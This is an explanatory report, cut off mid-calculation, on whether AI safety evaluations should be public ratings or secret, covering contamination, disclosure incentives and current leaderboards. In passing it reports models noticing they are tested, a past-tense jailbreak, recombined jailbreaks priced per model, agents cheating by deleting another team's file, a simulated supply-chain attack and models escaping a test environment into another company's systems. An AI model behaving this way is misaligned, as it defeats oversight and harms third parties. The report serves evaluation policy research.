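# Should AI Safety Evaluations Be Public Ratings or Kept Secret?

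## What an AI safety evaluation is and which parts of it can be published

An AI safety evaluation is a test of what harm an AI model can do or help with, how well its safeguards hold, or how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, describes the aim as measuring the "safety-relevant capabilities or behaviors of a model or system". Developers run these tests on their own models, and governments and independent groups also run them. Decisions about releasing a model depend partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written for policymakers.

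People who agree that these tests matter disagree about who should see the tests and their results. Some want public ratings, meaning a score or grade for each named model, like the stars a new car gets for its crash tests. Others would hide the questions so that developers cannot train a model to pass them. A third group would share the findings only among the developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government. An evaluation has several parts, and it is possible to publish some and withhold the rest instead of choosing one level of secrecy for all of them.

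All these tests measure risk only indirectly, and this limitation explains much of the argument. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that evaluators measure something related to the risk. For a biological attack, which nobody would stage as a test, they might measure whether the model supplies relevant information or shortens the time a person needs to make a plan. The score is therefore a proxy, and it can improve while the risk stays the same.

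### The kinds of safety evaluation

A dangerous-capability test measures how much harm a model could do or help somebody else do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested models since November 2023, measures hacking skill with "capture the flag" exercises. The model gets software tools and has to find a flag hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests up to 2025, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

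To measure the most a model can do, evaluators want its protections removed. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks developers for a "helpful only" version of the model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. In a safeguard test, evaluators leave the protections on and try to get past them, usually through red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers got past a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A single overall grade could easily give the same mark to a very capable model with strong safeguards and a weak model with none.

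Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to do harm. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the opportunity to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

One weakness of behavioural tests is that the model may notice it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Claude 4.6, a model developed by Anthropic. The model remarked so often on seeming to be in an evaluation that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well-behaved the model was. Hiding the questions from the developer would not by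 itself have solved this problem.

### Who runs them

Most testing happens inside the companies, which usually report some of their results in a system card, a document they publish when they release a model. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule), four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry interviewees described internal systems of red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and said that their own safety evaluations did not use published benchmarks. Five interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that the scores outsiders can see may come from largely different tests than the ones that guide a company's decisions.

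Third-party evaluators are organisations that test models they did not build, so they depend on the developer for access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators can often only send the model prompts and read its answers, and that they tend to have only days to do so. Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

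In 2026, some outside evaluators gained deeper access to AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how an employee of METR, another independent evaluator, spent three weeks in March attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some rules now call for outside scrutiny as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent external evaluation. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it, which checks the company's conduct more than it tests the model.

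The remaining group is government institutes, which can draw on secret knowledge of threats that a private evaluator would lack. Britain's AI Security Institute is not a regulator, though, and has been wary of giving verdicts. In its early lessons, it judged the science too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

### Five things to publish or withhold

The test items are the questions, prompts or tasks, and there are options between full publication and complete secrecy. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) sorts benchmarks into those that are fully public, public without the answers, open only to researchers, or closed to all outsiders. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for one sample item, with a note on how representative it is.

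The method and scoring rules cover how many items there were, who or what graded the answers, and which score would count as alarming. A tester can disclose all of this without revealing any questions, but testers often withhold some of it. According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade body, the UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The institute has released Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests, for anyone to use, but it keeps the tests themselves secret.

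Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, distinguish reviews by their timing: some happen when the developer chooses, some on a fixed schedule, some after a trigger such as an incident, and some as unannounced spot checks. An evaluator who arrives unannounced sees normal working conditions, even when the company knows exactly what the evaluator will look for. Timing also matters because a developer may change a model between the test and the release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, therefore includes the version tested, the time from test to publication, and which audiences saw the results at each stage.

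Detailed results are the findings and the evidence behind them. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure for embedded assessments: nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report. They warn that readers of a bare statement may assume the review found no problems. But evaluators can have good reason to withhold details. The AI Security Institute says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. Developers also vary widely in what they promise to disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' written safety policies and gave them scores from 0% to 77% for openness about evaluation results, with Anthropic scoring highest.

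The grade is the short public verdict on a named model or company, given as stars, a letter or a rank. Evaluators can publish a good deal without one. The UK institute's figure for apprentice-level cyber tasks, for example, is an average over models, so readers can use it to see how fast the field is moving but not which product to avoid.

The table sets out how five regimes usually handle these parts. Practice varies within each row.

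| Regime | Test items | Method and scoring | Timing | Detailed results | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash test | Public | Public | Broadly predictable | Public | Public, as stars |
| Unannounced restaurant inspection with a posted grade | Public, as hygiene rules | Public | Hidden | Often public | Public, on the premises |
| AI leaderboard with private items | Hidden | Mostly public | Known to the developer | Scores public, individual answers hidden | Public, as a score or rank |
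| Confidential government test | Hidden | Outline public, details hidden | Agreed with the developer | Shared with the developer and government; selected findings public | None |
| Developer's internal test | Mostly hidden | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides; some appear in the system card | None that allows comparison with rivals |

Deciding whether a safety evaluation should be public or secret involves at least two choices: whether to hide the test items and whether to hide the results. A crash test hides neither, a leaderboard with private items hides only the items, and a confidential government test hides both. A developer can also hide only the results, by running a well-known public benchmark and not publishing a poor score. *Evaluation Cards* treats this as a "file-drawer" risk. The timing of a test can also be hidden, as in restaurant inspections, where the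 rules and the grade are public and only the date is concealed.

### Three ideas behind the dispute

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in the 1970s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, for the popular wording. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, lists four mechanisms taken from the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. First, choosing the top scorer also selects for luck. Second, a relation that held for ordinary scores can break down at extreme ones. Third, increasing something that is only correlated with safety may not improve safety. Fourth, a producer can game the measure by deliberately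 raising the score without a matching improvement in what it stands for, and only this mechanism requires bad faith.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, since developers gather training text from the internet, where tests are published. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when researchers removed one of the answer options from questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4 could supply the missing option 57% of the time. That is hard to do without having seen the exam, so it suggests contamination but does not prove it.

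Contamination can hurt a developer's results as well as improve them. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, which gives the developer a reason to train it to refuse or fail the known questions. On a safeguard test, training against a published list of attacks could produce a perfect score while leaving the model open to attacks that are not on the list.

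Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more than the other. The standard illustration is the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, as laid out in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001). Suppose half the cars are good and half are "lemons", and buyers would pay $10,000 for a good one and $4,000 for a lemon but cannot tell them apart. The most a sensible buyer will offer is the average, $7,000. If the owner of a good car values it at $8,000, that owner keeps it, and only lemons remain on sale. In general, good products leave the market when

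v_H > λw_L + (1 − λ)w_H,

where v_H is what a good product is worth to its seller, w_L and w_H are what bad and good products are worth to buyers, and λ is the share of bad ones.

AI developers know how their models did on internal tests, but their customers mostly don't. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a small artificial market to study how this affects people's choices. Participants could hand tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about the systems, they were poor at judging when to rely on them. When they could see each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, they avoided most of the bad ones, though the benefit was smaller when most of the systems were bad. The result is encouraging for disclosure, but it applies only partly to safety,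 because a bad choice in the experiment hurt the person who made it. Many of the harms that safety evaluations test for fall on third parties, and buyers may not care much about dangers to other people.

### Where the three views part

The case for public ratings starts from information asymmetry. If outsiders can see which developer is safer, customers, investors, insurers and the press can reward that developer, a pressure known as market discipline. The case for confidential results is that developers will admit evaluators more readily, and show them more, if bad findings stay private, and that a detailed account of a weakness may help an attacker exploit it. These two positions conflict directly. The case for hiding the questions starts from Goodhart's law and contamination, and is compatible with either publishing every score or keeping the results confidential.

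Much depends on whether published scores change what producers do. Even an accurate rating can have no effect if nobody with power over the producer acts on it. One benchmark builder whom Li and colleagues interviewed doubted that a bad score has different consequences from a good one, and thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks for public relations.

Crash tests and AI safety evaluations also differ in whether publishing the test spoils it as a measure. This depends partly on how closely the test resembles what it stands for. If preparing for the test is nearly the same as becoming safer, keeping it secret has little benefit. A carmaker that designs for a known crash has at least built a car that does better in that crash, but a developer that trains a model to refuse a hundred known prompts may have achieved very little beyond them.

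The views also differ on whether secrecy can be kept and trusted. Running hidden test items on a developer's own servers may reveal them to the developer, so the AI Security Institute wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. Trust is harder, because outsiders cannot check findings they never see. Some contracts could make this worse by including an exit clause, discussed by Charnock and colleagues in their work on embedded assessments, that would let a developer block publication of the findings. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve developers scored zero on committing to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

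## The case for publishing safety ratings

Many advocates of public ratings use car crash tests as their model. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for families, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test chatbots the way independent laboratories test cars. Reed (2026) complained in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* that chatbots reach children with less attention to safety than pyjamas do.

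The argument for ratings depends on four claims. Buyers cannot see how safe a model is, and a common score would let them compare models. Buyers, or others with power over the developer, would act on the comparison, and developers would then find it cheaper to improve than to lose business. If any of these claims is false, ratings would not put pressure on developers.

### From a published score to a safer model

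A parent can easily find out whether a chatbot is good at algebra, but not how it would answer a child who is thinking about suicide. John Giannandrea, a former head of AI strategy at Apple who advises the youth institute, accepts that companies invest in making their models as good as they can, "but there's no independent measure of that" (Duffy, *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*, CNN). Dixon, who is at the institute, complains in *What we've learned from three years of testing AI* that every AI company sets its own safety standards.

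Without a common test, buyers cannot compare even the results that companies publish. In late 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for published results from 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks. Thirteen of the models had none, not even for an earlier version, and no model had a current result on more than three of the five. They then ran all five benchmarks on all 24 models and published the scores in *HELM Safety*.

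To use the scores, buyers also need to know which system each one belongs to. Kaiyom and colleagues criticised the UK's AI Security Institute for reporting results on five models without naming them. MLCommons, an industry consortium, later graded 39 AI systems on how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and also withheld their names.

Who has a reason to act on a rating depends on who would get hurt. The market argument fits children's chatbots fairly well, because the family that chooses the product also bears the risk. But it only works if families can avoid the product. In July 2026 the youth institute rated the AI answers in Google Search an unacceptable risk to children, and Common Sense Media (2026) pointed out that parents and schools cannot turn them off. The press can still bring such a rating to people who would never look it up. When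 the institute gave ChatGPT the same rating in October, the news site Axios covered it in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026).

The argument is weaker for misuse, such as help with a biological attack. The nonprofit FAR.AI, which ranks models by how hard it is to get past their safeguards, observes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others. The danger therefore depends on the least secure model available to the attacker, who could go on using it even if every honest customer switched to a safer one. A rating reduces this risk only if the lowest-rated developer improves its safeguards, or if somebody with power over that developer insists on it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could do so by buying only models that meet a minimum standard.

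A developer that cares only about money will improve a model's safety when

c < rΔ,

where c is the cost of the improvement, Δ is the rise in the score, and r is what each extra point is worth in business. If nobody outside the company sees the score, r is zero, and the developer will improve only for other reasons, such as conscience or the law. Publication is meant to raise r. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, told Duffy that he hopes for a "race to the top", and Dixon wants companies to run that race "because the market demands it".

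There is some evidence about c. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already use the methods that would close the gaps. Improvement is therefore feasible, but the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. The inequality also implies that developers have more reason to game the ratings wherever gaming takes fewer resources than real improvement, which is awkward for advocates of publishing them.

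### Why developers do not all publish voluntarily

If customers prefer safer AI, the safest developer should want to publish its score even without a rating scheme. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this incentive can spread until every seller publishes, a process economists call unraveling.

Suppose five developers have true safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own score, publishing is free, and nobody can lie. Buyers reward each developer according to the score they expect it to have. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, which is 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 do better by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent ones have 1, 2 or 3, and they expect 2, so the developer with 3 publishes. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes, and buyers can infer that the last one has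 a 1. The same reasoning works for any group of silent firms, because buyers credit each member with the group's average and any member above that average gains by publishing.

The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran almost exactly this game in a laboratory, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and the other player guessed it. Guessers earned more when they were accurate, while the informed players earned more when the guess was high. Informed players usually revealed high numbers but often hid low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, so informed players earned more by hiding low numbers. Repeated feedback about the true numbers made guessers more sceptical.

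AI buyers get little feedback of that kind. A family may use a chatbot for years without learning how it handles a crisis, and nobody wants to wait for an attack to find out how a model handles bioweapons requests. Other assumptions fail too, since a developer can choose which test to report, and the published number may not be the one buyers would have asked for. Testing also costs money, so a developer that reports no result may never have run the test.

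In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, and the results resemble partial unraveling. The nonprofit sent every company a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they finished in the bottom four places. But this is weak evidence that companies with worse safety choose silence, because the panel also grades companies on whether they answer, and it has less evidence in favour of those that don't.

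Advocates see the failure of unraveling as a reason for ratings that do not depend on a company's consent. The Youth AI Safety Institute asks each company for information and completes its evaluation whether or not the company replies, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

### Why developers' own scores are hard to compare

A law could require every developer to publish its internal results, but the scores might not be comparable. A score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance, such as by giving it better tools, better prompts or more attempts.

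Results from 2024 and 2025 show how large the effect can be. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.51 when METR tested it and 0.21 when Anthropic did. Its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's testing. Anyone who compared Anthropic's score for the new model with METR's score for the old one would conclude that the new model was much worse at research. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

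Google DeepMind raised its model's score on one AI-research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts at each task. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, performance rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the tests with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities. In both cases, the weaker testing made the model look less capable and so less dangerous. A developer that wants to release a model has little incentive to test it more thoroughly, though these cases don't show that anyone meant to mislead.

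Reporting has improved since then, at least among the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now document structured elicitation, including tests on helpful-only versions of their models. The same review found that companies rarely state numerical thresholds for when a result should trigger stronger safeguards, and that almost none gets a truly independent review of its evaluations. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, which tests how much an AI system helps people do harm, for the flagship models reviewed.

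Developers now explain their tests better, but they still run different ones. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, companies have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its own predecessor, which shows whether the model improved but not how it compares with competitors' models. This is a good argument for having one tester run the same test on every company's models, but a much weaker one for forcing developers to publish whatever numbers they have.

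### What the current schemes measure

Several organisations now publish comparisons, which do not all rate the same thing. The Future of Life Institute rates companies. Seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to June 2026 on 37 indicators and gave each company a letter grade in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The overall score is the average of these grades on the American school scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) got a D-, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

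Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks. Most of the rest concern what a company does, promises or discloses, and the organisation admits it cannot verify companies' claims or easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A good grade is therefore better evidence of responsible conduct than of how a particular model will behave.

FAR.AI's leaderboard rates each model's safeguards by how much it would cost an attacker with FAR.AI's tools to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines this as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every area tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost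 $24. Breaking the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Those figures date from July 2026, and some of the models already have successors. They are also based on a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

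Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which is broader. By early December 2026, it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It publishes each result separately and keeps the test items private. Its safeguard tests measure the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

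The tracker also measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

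Artificial Analysis, a company best known for comparing models' capability and price, launched a safety index on 1 December. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones of the same kind, with more weight on the refusals. Counting refusals alone would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Four of the index's five evaluations were already public, and the company built the fifth to test whether models still refuse when prompted with common tricks. The index omits bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. It measures how well a model distinguishes clearly bad requests from good ones, which is only part of safety.

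The Youth AI Safety Institute rates whole products, as children use them, on a five-level scale from minimal to unacceptable risk. Its researchers pose as teenagers, where possible on accounts with child protections on. For the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, they tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the researchers thought it should have made. The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

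### Where the schemes agree and disagree

The table compares results for five developers. From left to right, the columns come from the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI, Gray Swan and the Youth AI Safety Institute, with some older youth ratings from Common Sense Media. A dash means this comparison has no figure.

| Developer | Company practices | Cost to find a universal jailbreak | Runs in which the agent cheated | Risk to children and teenagers |
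|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5: over $14,000 | Among the seven lowest | Claude: moderate |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.6 Sol: over $14,000 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | ChatGPT for Teens: unacceptable |
| Google | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | AI in Google Search: unacceptable; Gemini Under 13: high |
| Meta | 1.32 | — | — | Meta AI: unacceptable |
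| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.5: $58 | — | Grok: unacceptable |

The first three columns mostly agree. Anthropic and OpenAI do best, followed by Google, while xAI does badly in both columns where it appears. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the safest on the center's own index of risks. Agreement between separate testers is some evidence that they are measuring something real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the schemes share material. For example, the Future of Life Institute's panel used benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety.

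The ratings differ most for OpenAI, which ranks second among companies and close to the top on safeguards, yet has the worst possible rating for teenagers. These results are compatible because FAR.AI measured how much a determined attacker would have to spend to get help with weapons or hacking, while the youth institute measured what happens when a troubled 14-year-old talks to the product and whether the parents get an alert. A developer can spend heavily on stopping attackers and neglect protections for teenagers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also raised alleged cases of self-harm and wrongful death involving OpenAI's products and gave the company a C for current harms, but its overall score includes five other areas.

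A disagreement over Grok is harder to explain away. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5 Labs, ranks Grok 4.7 High third for model security, behind two Claude models. FAR.AI had found Grok 4.5 the weakest of the four models it tested. The developer may have improved its safeguards between the two versions, or the two tests may measure different things under the name of security. Nobody can tell which from the rankings alone. A buyer who saw only one of them would think the question was more settled than it is.

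### Whether one grade misleads

Critics object that a single grade hides differences among risks. They have a point, especially when the grade is an average. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, meaning its preparation for extreme risks from future systems. In an average, the higher grade offsets the lower one, but it isn't obvious why openness should make up for a lack of preparation. A company-wide grade can also hide differences among the company's products. On Gray Swan's cheating test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model.

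The Youth AI Safety Institute handles this best, by not averaging. It rates each product on eight principles but bases the overall rating on how severe and how likely each documented harm is. A severe harm counts as high risk even when it is unlikely, and as unacceptable when it is merely infrequent. A negligible harm never rises above low risk. The institute explains that averaging would let strengths in some areas offset failures in "life-or-death ones".

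The rule changed the overall rating of ChatGPT for Teens, which got two ratings of unacceptable, four of high and two of moderate. If the five levels are numbered from 1 to 5, with 5 as unacceptable, the average is exactly 4, or high risk, which is one level better than the overall rating the institute gave.

When the worst failure decides the headline grade, the grade can't help a parent choose among products that share the bottom rating, as ChatGPT for Teens, Grok, Meta AI and Google's search answers do. Their developers also can't raise the grade with a partial improvement, which weakens the incentive that ratings are supposed to create. Gray Swan avoids both problems by publishing separate results, but readers then have to decide how much each of sixteen numbers for GPT-6.2 Astra matters. Ratings should probably combine a headline grade that severe failures can lower with the separate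 scores beneath it, which is roughly what the youth institute already does.

The other worry is false reassurance. A system that does well on ordinary prompts may do badly when someone attacks it. Among the 39 systems that MLCommons tested, none scored better against jailbreaks than on the plain safety test. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since a model that withstood its attacks might fail against others. Buyers may well ignore such warnings. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers feared "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Grading against a fixed standard gives some protection, because even the best company may get a grade that would not help it sell its products. The top grade in the institute's index was only a C+.

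Without an independent rating, buyers still get reassurance from the developer. OpenAI promised stronger protections in ChatGPT for Teens, including notifications to parents about dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. Its testers received alerts only on accounts that already had weeks of such conversations. A parent who relied on OpenAI's description would have trusted the product more than it deserved, and it took a published outside test to show this.

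Ratings can also go out of date, which is a harder problem for AI than for cars. As Duffy notes, AI models may gain new capabilities every week or month, whereas a physical product may change little once it is on sale. The youth institute found that some of ChatGPT's protections became worse after the teen mode arrived, so a rating from July would have been too high by September. The remedy is to put the version and date on every rating and to test again after each important change, but this is expensive. The youth institute covers only the risks to children, and its starting budget is $20 million a year.

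## The case for hiding the test questions

Ratings can become less informative as developers learn what is on the test. Advocates of hidden tests therefore want testers to withhold the questions, but they usually still want testers to publish the scores, as Gray Swan does.

A developer can get an undeserved score for its model by accident, by training on material that resembles the test, or by entering many versions and publishing only the best result. Hiding the questions works well against accidents, less well against training on similar material, and hardly at all against publishing only the best result. Most of the evidence comes from tests of mathematics and programming, not safety, but it should apply to any safety test where a high score helps the developer's business, such as a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

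### How test items get into the training data

A model can be trained on test questions even if nobody cheats. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways test questions get into training data. Developers may pick up a benchmark's own files, along with blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss its questions. The question-and-answer sets they use to turn a model into an assistant may contain similar items. Some developers also add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

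For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained dozens of small language models from scratch and mixed up to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, into the training text. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Even the largest model was tiny by commercial standards, so the results don't show how many copies it would take to distort a commercial model's score.

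Released models provide more direct evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a November study of 20 benchmarks, looked at base models, which have had only their general training on text. Some reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. The change in ranking matters more for a rating scheme, because buyers could still tell which model was best if contamination raised every score equally.

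Another way to detect the problem is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8k, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, as Cruz and Aji (2026) describe in *LLM Olympiad*. Accuracy dropped by up to 13% on the new problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families. If the new problems were as hard as the old ones, the drop shows how much familiarity with the test had raised those models' scores.

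### Training on material that resembles the test

Developers can find and delete exact copies of test items in their training text, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and AI-generated text can still lead a model to the right answer. Such material can raise scores a lot. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, cite a 2023 experiment in which a small Llama model, after extra training on reworked test material, matched the much larger GPT-4 on benchmarks such as MMLU.

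In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers trained models on near-duplicates of some of a benchmark's items, at about the rate such duplicates occur naturally. The models' scores improved on the benchmark's other items but not on related benchmarks. The models had become better at that test without getting better at the skill it was supposed to measure.

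Publishing half of a test and hiding the other half may not solve the problem, because training on the public half may raise the score on the hidden half too. A hidden test gives better protection if its authors write it independently of anything developers have seen.

### How SWE-bench Verified stopped working

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of a problem in it, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and many developers quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to do the same.

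OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was that the tests required a detail missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, so they rejected fixes that worked.

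The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes.

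These problems make each other worse. About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%. Near that ceiling, the easiest way to gain another point is to remember an answer that nobody could work out from the question. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added, so the audit is good evidence that the scores had become unreliable, but it does not show how wrong they were. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

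OpenAI concluded that the field needs more privately written tests. Those would deal with leaked answers, but leaks may not have been the only problem here. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench tasks. Developers could do the same with a hidden test if they knew what kind of task to expect.

### Entering many versions and publishing the best

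Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that started in 2023, has no fixed list of questions to leak. Members of the public type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, much as game results produce a chess player's rating.

Companies still gained an advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests between 243 models and found that the Arena let a few companies test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

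To test whether this helps, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the difference could easily have been chance, but a company that sees both scores can still benefit by publishing the higher one. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

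Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and the others on the leaderboard, and two pairs of entries are not many. The basic effect, though, follows from simple statistics. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model that are all equally safe, and each gives a safe answer 90% of the time. The tester gives each version 1,000 items. Chance will move the scores around 90%, with a standard deviation of

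√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

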